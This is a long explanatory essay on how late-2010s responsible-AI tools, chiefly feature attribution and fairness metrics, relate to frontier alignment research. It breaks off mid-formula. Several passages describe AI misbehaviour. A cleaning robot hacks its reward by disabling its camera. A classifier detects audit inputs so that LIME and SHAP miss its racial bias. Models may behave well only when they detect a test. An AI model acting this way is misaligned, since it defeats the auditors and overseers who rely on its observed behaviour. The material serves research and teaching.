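# Which responsible AI techniques of the late 2010s carried over into frontier alignment work

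## Responsible AI around 2018 and what counts as carrying over

Responsible AI is the research and company practice, established by about 2018, that aims to make machine-learning systems fair, explainable, private, robust and accountable. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and to check whether it does. By 2026 it mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, most of which write text. Some responsible AI tools carried over into alignment work, as one would expect from fields that share several aims and a good deal of mathematics. Whether a given tool did depends partly on how one defines carrying over.

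### Who built the tools, and for which systems

*The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) traces the term "responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms applied it to research programmes meant to bring their products into line with public expectations. The work itself is somewhat older. Google's *AI Principles 2021 Progress Update* (2021) dates the company's user research on algorithmic fairness to 2014 and its machine-learning fairness initiative to 2016.

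Scandals made the work urgent. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that a risk score American courts used in bail and sentencing was racially biased. In 2018, at the first meeting of the conference now known as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed worst on darker-skinned women. News reports also raised concerns about bias in recruiting software.

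Companies responded with principles and then with software. In 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free software package with more than 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, *AI Fairness 360*, 2018). Microsoft Research developed Fairlearn, which addresses harms of allocation (who gets the loan) and of quality of service (for whom the product works badly), according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Google reported more than 75 research papers and 12 new open-source tools in *Responsible AI*, a progress note one year after its 2018 AI Principles. One of the tools, the What-If Tool, let people inspect a model for bias without writing code.

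Most of this software was designed for classifiers, which take an input and return one label from a fixed set, such as repay or default, hire or reject, cat or dog. AI Fairness 360, for example, requires its user to name a "favourable label", such as receiving a loan or not being arrested, and a "protected attribute", such as race or gender, that divides people into groups. The datasets that ship with it include German credit records, American census incomes and the reoffending scores from the ProPublica dispute. Bellamy and colleagues designed the architecture to allow for text and images, but the code they describe works on tables.

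Definitions of responsible AI varied slightly between documents. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, centred it on fairness, explainability and accountability, and added privacy. Google's *Request for Information (RFI): Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, names fairness, explainability, privacy and security. Nearly everything that counted as responsible AI falls into four families of techniques.

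Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. A rejected applicant, for example, might learn that income counted heavily and postcode hardly at all. Feature attribution is the main kind of post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the fact for a model not built to be understandable.

Fairness metrics compare a model's decisions or mistakes across groups of people. Mitigation algorithms reduce the differences between groups by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's outputs.

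Privacy methods limit what a model can reveal about the people whose records it learned from. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training. Federated learning trains a shared model on users' own devices, so the raw data stays on those devices.

Robustness methods are meant to keep a model's answers correct when its inputs change, whether by accident or through an attack. The standard attack used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Adversarial training, the standard defence, added such examples to the training data.

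These families were not equally mature. Google told NIST in 2019 that the best defences against adversarial examples were still too unreliable for production, and advised developers in most cases not to build systems where a successful attack would do serious damage. Many companies had also not put their published principles into practice. Tollon and Vallor cite a count of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines, only half of which had taken any concrete step to apply them. Developers who ran the tests could report the results in documents such as model cards.

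### Alignment research in the same years

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a convenient starting point for the alignment agenda of the period. Google Brain researchers led the paper, with co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford (OpenAI, *Concrete AI safety problems*, 2016). "AI safety" was then the usual name for much of what people now call alignment. The paper is about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected.

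"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The first two arise when its designers give it the wrong objective. If they reward it only for speed and cleanliness, it may knock over a vase that stands in its shortest path (a negative side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it registers no mess (reward hacking). The third, scalable oversight, arises when the designers have the right objective but can't check it often enough. The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to rule on every object. The last two arise when the objective is fine but the learning process goes wrong. A robot that learns by trial and error might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and one that learned its habits in an office might do something dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional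 shift).

Distributional shift occurs when a developer trains a model on examples from one distribution, p₀, and users then give it inputs from another, p*. Amodei and colleagues want the model to often perform well on p* and to detect when it is performing badly. One remedy assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same while the mix of inputs changes. The developer can then weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs that are more common in use than in training count for more. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption from the data, and that the estimate becomes highly variable when the two distributions are far apart.

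Robustness was therefore on the alignment list from the beginning. The paper illustrates it with ordinary classifiers, such as a speech recogniser that was trained on clean recordings and fails confidently on noisy ones, and a diagnostic system so overconfident that nobody can check its decisions. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives a similar example, a cat detector trained only on house cats and dogs, which has no way to infer that wild cats are cats. Amodei and colleagues propose noisy and accented speech as a test bed for distributional shift. Google's submission to NIST treats nearly the same failure as a fairness problem, using the example of a speech recogniser trained on American adults that fails on teenagers' slang, regional dialects and people who stutter.

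The other three families were outside the core agenda. Amodei and colleagues list privacy, fairness and transparency near the end as related problems, describe each in a sentence, and say they strongly support work on privacy and fairness. They list security against attackers there too, so the 2016 paper covered accidental shift but left deliberate attacks to others. Safety research soon included attacks as well. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) calls such inputs a concrete problem in AI safety because even simple models already behave in ways their designers did not intend. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on the 2016 paper, helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which places robustness first among its four problems, ahead of monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

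The agendas did differ in where they looked for the cause of a failure. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue, roughly, that safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame a social system whose old inequities the software repeats at scale. The difference is one of emphasis, and a single case can support both readings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems to real deployments and looks for aspects of each failure that the original framework misses.

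### How a language model works

In 2016, neither community had today's chatbots to study. Alignment researchers now test language models, and readers need only a few terms to follow what happened when researchers applied the older tools to these models.

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many simple units, and the strength of a connection between two units is a weight. A language model is a very large network of this kind that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these single steps. For a text of three tokens, a, b and c, the product is as follows, where the upright bar means "given":

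$$P(abc) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid ab)$$

To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that represents the token. Each layer transforms this list, and the intermediate results are called activations. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last activation. In an image model, the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to faces or objects.

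The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts the next token at each position. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token to compute the error. It then computes the gradient, a list of numbers giving, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

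The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives a small model the same message before and after the second stage, post-training. The message comes from someone who is overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model treats it as a passage to extend, since nothing has marked it as one side of a conversation. Post-training adds that marking. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Much alignment work happens during post-training or tests the resulting model.

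Gradients can also show how a model's output would change if the input changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed. OpenAI's 2017 article describes making an adversarial example by starting with a picture of an aeroplane, finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises, and changing the picture slightly in that direction. Several attribution methods use the same calculation to measure how important each part of the input is to the output.

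### Fixed labels and open-ended text

A loan classifier has two possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. The software usually samples from the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. In *Who is Responsible?*, a survey of generative systems, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) make the general point that developers worked out responsible AI principles for predictive systems, whereas generative outputs are open-ended and hard to enumerate.

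This affected each family differently. An attribution method explains one number, such as the probability of default, but a paragraph results from a hundred successive choices, each with its own probabilities. Measuring an error rate requires a correct answer, and a request for help with an email has none. A text model can print passages of its training data verbatim, whereas a classifier mostly leaks private data through what an attacker can infer from its scores. An attacker who gets a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon has plainly succeeded, but measuring a text model's robustness requires people to decide first which of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies count as failures.

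*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) takes the strongest position on fairness. It argues that the formal fairness frameworks are intractable for general-purpose language models, even on a single nontrivial metric, because populations and uses vary too much and each combination has its own requirements. This argument applies to certifying a model as fair for every use at once. When a company uses a language model to sort job applications into two groups, the model is acting as a classifier, and the old fairness metrics apply to its decisions.

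Labs also build dedicated classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions filters placed around a general-purpose model to detect and block harmful inputs or outputs. Such a filter has two labels, allow and block, and researchers can count its errors under attack, much as they could with an image classifier in 2017.

### Four verdicts and two questions

"Carried over" can mean several things. Suppose that in 2018 a bank's analysts check their loan classifier with a surname swap. They run every application through twice, changing only the applicant's surname, and count how often the decision flips. Years later, an alignment team at a frontier lab could relate to that test in any of four ways.

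| Verdict | What it requires | The surname swap |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Same procedure, same purpose | The team gives a language model pairs of loan applications that differ only in the surname and counts changed recommendations, to find discrimination |
| Adapted | Same mathematics or test design, new object or purpose | The team keeps the pairs and the count, but the only difference within a pair is a line stating that the conversation is a test; the aim is to find out whether the model behaves better under observation |
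| Superseded | Same purpose, new procedure | The team still looks for discrimination by surname, but has a second model search real conversations for it |
| Dropped | Neither in use | Nobody in alignment work runs the swap or looks for discrimination by surname in another way |

A technique counts as adapted rather than adopted only if what it measures or what people want from it has changed. Applying it to a language model instead of a loan classifier is not enough, because then nothing from 2018 could count as adopted. Some cases will still be arguable, particularly where a method has changed so much that one researcher sees a new version and another sees a replacement.

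Two further questions apply to every case. The first is whether there is documented evidence that the later work drew on the earlier work. A citation to the bank's paper, reused code or a shared author would count. If the team had never heard of the bank and got the idea of matched pairs from medical trials, the methods are similar but the bank contributed nothing. Similar mathematics is weak evidence of a connection, since both fields draw on the same statistics, and gradients are common throughout machine learning.

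Whether a tool has carried over also depends on who uses it. Frontier labs employ product teams, lawyers and compliance staff as well as alignment researchers, and those other staff may regularly use a test that no alignment researcher relies on. If a lab runs the surname swap before each release because a bank that buys the model asks for the figures, but the alignment team never looks at them, the test is still used at a frontier lab but has not become part of alignment work.

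## Feature attribution and the tests that damaged its standing, 2016 to 2020

In the late 2010s, interpreting a neural network usually meant feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Most machine-learning research was then about image classification, where the dominant method was gradient-based saliency, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of interpretability research. A saliency map shows the scores as a picture, in which the brightest pixels mattered most to the label. LIME and SHAP, the other popular tools, also work on tables and text.

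From 2017 on, experiments found that attribution scores could be independent of the model, too sensitive to the input, or manipulated by a dishonest developer to show whatever they wanted. These weaknesses follow from how each method computes its scores.

### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier at all, since it needs only the model's outputs. Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear close to a single input. Given a film review that a model has labelled positive, LIME works as follows:

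1. It turns the review into a row of switches, one per word, all of them on. In a picture, each switch controls a patch of similar pixels.
2. It makes thousands of variants by switching off random sets of words.
3. It runs the model on every variant and records the probability of "positive".
4. It weights each variant, giving more weight to those closer to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, with non-zero coefficients for only a few words. Those coefficients are the explanation.

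In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where f is the original model, x the review, z a variant and z′ its row of switches. The weight π_x(z) equals exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original and σ sets how fast distant variants stop counting. The last term, Ω(g), keeps the explanation short by ruling out any g that uses more than K words.

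Ribeiro and colleagues had good evidence that LIME's explanations were useful. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On religious web pages from outside the newsgroups, the classifier scored 57.3%, while a version without many of the spurious words scored 69.0%. People with no machine-learning training could usually pick the better of the two from the explanations, even though the worse one had higher accuracy on the newsgroup data.

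In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

In these cases the fault was crude and a person could recognise it at a glance. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on simple models known to rely on at most ten words, and it recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. They acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is highly non-linear even near the input. LIME also draws its variants of the input at random and leaves several settings to the user, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that this makes the explanations uncertain.

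### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a base value plus one number per feature. They proposed choosing the numbers by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and notes how much the prediction moves as each one joins. Since the movement depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders. The credit for feature i is

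$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where F is the full set of features, S is a set that leaves out i, and f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a loan model gives a repayment probability of 0.2 with no information about the applicant, 0.5 given only income, 0.3 given only savings, and 0.9 given both. Income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.45. Savings adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.25. The two credits add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9.

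Lundberg and Lee proved that, within this family, only Shapley values have three properties together. The scores add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A missing feature gets zero (missingness). And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall (consistency). LIME's usual weights break the first or the last of these. With a different weighting,

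$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where M is the number of features and |z′| the number switched on, and with no penalty on length, LIME's regression returns the Shapley values. This version is Kernel SHAP.

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20, so the software has to sample them. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so Kernel SHAP fills the gap with values from other records and averages the results, usually assuming that the features are independent. It may therefore run the model on impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

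### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The gradient methods are much cheaper, but they need access to the network itself. The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Multiplying it by the input's own value gives gradient times input:

$$x_i \times \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, described the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They also showed that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network using its own rules, reduces to the same product in piecewise linear networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that several rival methods were closely related.

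Slopes can mislead where a function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

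Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct total. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Four evenly spaced points are enough here, because the slopes at x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average ½.

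Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They argued that their method was the only one of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets.

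Still, methods that satisfy good axioms can disagree, and the axioms do not determine which answer is right. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with both baselines at 0 and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley's rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". They had turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. Later researchers avoided this problem by changing something whose effect on a faithful explanation they could predict.

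### Small changes to the input

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks that classified the same pictures of handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second took values from −1 to 0. An adjustment to the second network's first layer cancelled the shift exactly, so the two networks had the same weights and gave the same answer for every picture. A faithful explanation should therefore be the same for both.

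Plain gradients passed, but gradient times input failed because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel value. The one-input function above fails the same way. At x = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After a shift of −1, the input is −0.5 and the score becomes −0.5, even though the output and slope are unchanged.

Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was a black image, which moved with the data, and failed when the baseline was all zeros. When Kindermans and colleagues used a chequered pattern as the shift, integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the pattern showed up in the explanation. They also drew a cat and computed a shift meant to put it into the attribution for a digit. The choice of baseline matters even without a shift. If the worked example used a baseline of 1 instead of 0, integrated gradients would assign the input zero attribution.

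In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used adversarial attacks to find small changes to an image that would most alter its saliency map without changing the predicted label. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified photographs. DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar's group, compares each unit's activation with a reference value. Even random noise that changed each pixel value by at most 8 units left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. In one picture of a lorry, the attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it, while the network still labelled the image "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

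It is debatable whether the method or the network is at fault. In the worked example, the slopes of 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01 are both correct, although the output hardly differs. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results, arguing that the saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each picture and that the network is fragile. This defends the method as a measurement, but it is less help to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led the model to classify it as "malignant" and gets different answers for two scans that look identical.

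### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a paper mostly from Google Brain, introduced the best-known test. The test replaces a network's weights, which hold everything the network has learned, with random numbers. If the saliency map stays the same, the map cannot have depended on what the network learned.

The researchers randomised the weights of a large image classifier layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights remained. At each stage they compared the new attribution map with the original, by eye and with several similarity measures. In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

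| Method | What happened to the map when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially (pass) |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last image-processing layer | Changed substantially (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | No change (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM, the product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | No change (fail) |
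| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | Still looked like the original, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying in practice, because people judge saliency maps by eye. When the test picture showed a bird, its outline was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to multiplying the gradient by the input, which gives zero where the picture is black and lets the picture's own structure show through elsewhere, whatever the gradient is. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model, and some were strikingly similar. A map can therefore outline the bird convincingly even when it reflects little of what the model has learned.

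*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the task. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it. On pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing it was never strong evidence in favour, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues themselves offered the checks as guidance rather than "a verdict on existing methods". The procedure has outlasted the maps that failed it, and researchers now run it on newer tools.

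### A biased classifier that hides from LIME and SHAP

The randomisation experiments covered gradient-based methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) described a separate problem with the two methods in its title. Both create unrealistic inputs, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of work experience, so a model can learn to distinguish these test inputs from real ones.

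Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to sell a racist classifier f to a court, and a regulator who will inspect it with LIME or SHAP. The company builds a harmless classifier ψ, which ignores race, and a detector that separates real records from artificial ones. It then sells the combination:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

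Real defendants get the racist decision, while the explanation software, which mostly queries the model with artificial records, mainly receives the output of ψ, the harmless model. The detector that tells real records from artificial ones is easy to train. The company perturbs its own data as LIME or SHAP would, labels the results "artificial", and trains an ordinary classifier on the real and perturbed records together.

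Slack and colleagues tried this on 6,172 defendants from the ProPublica dataset, 1,994 American communities with crime statistics, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden classifiers used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. They report that standard LIME and SHAP did not flag the protected attribute as important for any test case. Work on defences continues, including *SHLIME* (2025), which aims to foil this attack.

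The attack requires a developer who intends to deceive, so it is weak evidence of how LIME and SHAP perform on an honest bank's model. But an auditor cannot assume that the developer is honest. Alignment researchers have a similar worry about models that behave well only when they detect a test, although a model may learn to do this in training without anyone designing it.

### The dispute over attention

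Language researchers used attention weights as a kind of saliency map. An attention layer computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the network's next calculation. These weights are easy to plot over a sentence, and many people read them as an explanation.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They tested recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could give similar predictions. If a network classifies a review the same way whether its attention weights favor "superb" or "the", its attention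 to "superb" does not explain the classification.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text and inserted them into a trained model, although the model had learned its original weights together with its other parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. They then used the attention weights as fixed weights in a simpler model. Weights from ordinary training improved its performance, and the contrived ones did much worse, which suggests that the ordinary weights carry information about which words matter. On some datasets, though, a network with equal weights for every word did about as well as the original, so attention could not explain much there.

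The exchange was partly about what counts as an explanation. Attention fails if an explanation has to be the only possible account of a decision, but it may qualify, depending on the model and the task, if one reasonable account is enough. Language model researchers still publish attention maps, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (the same Sarah Wiegreffe) observe that these researchers now more often check the maps with causal experiments.

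### Rudin's argument and the replies

Most critics wanted better explanations, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wanted people to stop relying on explanations for important decisions. She argued this in her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*.

Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. Even an accurate explanation may leave out what people need to know. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly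 identical. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

She also argued that black-box models are usually not worth using, because simple models often do as well on tables with meaningful columns once analysts have prepared the data properly. For example, a short list of if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as the reoffending score from the ProPublica dispute. She thought ProPublica's analysis showed the danger of explaining a secret model. The journalists had approximated the score with a simple formula that depended on race, but the real score might not have used race that way.

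One reply is that accuracy rises as interpretability falls, from rule lists and linear models up to deep networks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) presents this usual view, and adds that it holds for complex problems, while simple models are competitive on simpler ones. That is compatible with Rudin's claim about criminal records and loan tables, but it limits where her advice applies. The paper also notes that even a linear model becomes hard to read when its inputs are correlated, so calling a model interpretable doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it.

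In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher answered the charge that explanations must be wrong by arguing that people learn from scientific models even though these also misrepresent their subjects. A physicist who ignores friction can still explain why a ball rolls. On this view, LIME's linear approximation of a model is an idealisation, and its inaccuracy is not in itself an objection. This seems right in principle, but physicists usually know when friction is small enough to ignore. The experiments of 2017 to 2019 suggest that users of attribution methods often do not know when a method's inaccuracies are small enough to ignore.

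Rudin's remedy can't be used on frontier models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or write software. Anyone who wants to understand such a model has to explain it after the fact, so Rudin's complaint about faithfulness applies in full.

### The impossibility theorems

The experiments left open the possibility that a better-designed attribution method would avoid these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, narrowed that possibility. Kim had also worked on the Kindermans and Adebayo papers. The theorems cover methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in output, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The scores from such methods can be no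 better than random guessing as a guide to how a model behaves near the input, and this holds for any reasonably flexible class of models.

The one-input example makes this less surprising. Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly larger x would raise the output at x = 2, and compares three functions:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Integrated gradients | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
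| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the same score in all three cases, although a small increase in x would do nothing in the first, help in the second and hurt in the third. A rejected loan applicant who sees a large positive score for income therefore can't infer that earning slightly more would help. The plain gradient, which is not complete, shows the effect of a small increase, though it was unsuitable for the earlier question of how the output got from 0 to 1.

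The theorems show what can happen in a flexible class of models, not that SHAP scores are random for a particular bank's model. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that one should decide exactly what one wants to know, then test it directly by running the model on suitable inputs. Repeated runs can do better than an elaborate attribution method.

### How circuit research got its name

By 2020, doubts about saliency methods had influenced the vocabulary of alignment. Chris Olah, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was working at OpenAI on circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a given task. In March 2020 his team began publishing a series of articles on circuits. In the first, they tried to understand how neurons work in terms of their weights, an approach Olah called "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah has confirmed more than once that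 he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. They add that scepticism about saliency was growing at the time, citing papers by Kindermans, Adebayo, Ghorbani and Slack, among others.

Circuit researchers defined their work partly by how it differed from feature attribution, which is good evidence of a connection, though an unusual kind. It doesn't prove that any one of the critical papers changed Olah's mind. Alignment researchers who wanted to know why a network behaved as it did could now study circuits instead of attributing its output to its inputs, so the verdict for attribution to inputs is "superseded". Researchers kept the underlying gradient calculations and later applied them to a network's internal components.

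The shift from images to text probably mattered too. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally and relied more on probes, attention maps and experiments on individual neurons. When some of the circuit researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where attribution had never been dominant. Many people now use the word "mechanistic" more loosely, for any study of a model's internals, causal or not.

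### LIME, SHAP and token attribution for language models

Outside alignment, people continued to use the older tools. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers, used a language model to select about 2,000 on interpreting language systems, and compared them across research fields. People who use language models without developing them, in fields such as medicine and social science, tended to choose SHAP and LIME and showed less interest in internal components. Calderon and Reichart attributed this to convenient software. Nearly half of the papers from outside language research used a newer alternative, in which a model writes explanations in plain language.

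Work in 2025 and 2026 adapts token attribution to language models that companies now supply over the internet, where customers typically send text and get text back without access to the gradients. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore returns to changing the input and observing the output, much as LIME does. But a language model's replies vary from run to run, so comparing one reply before a change with one after it shows little about the change's effect.

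Their method replaces a token with one of the tokens closest to it in meaning and collects many answers to each version of the prompt. It then tests whether answers to the altered prompt differ from the original answers more than the original answers differ from one another. In one example, a model's answers to a request for legal advice change with the person's name, which should be irrelevant, and an auditor could investigate further. Like Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, they want to find out which parts of an input a model relies on and whether it should.

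Shilpika and colleagues, most of them at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, take a different route. Their score for a prompt token compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when that token could have been anything:

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with the token unknown})}$$

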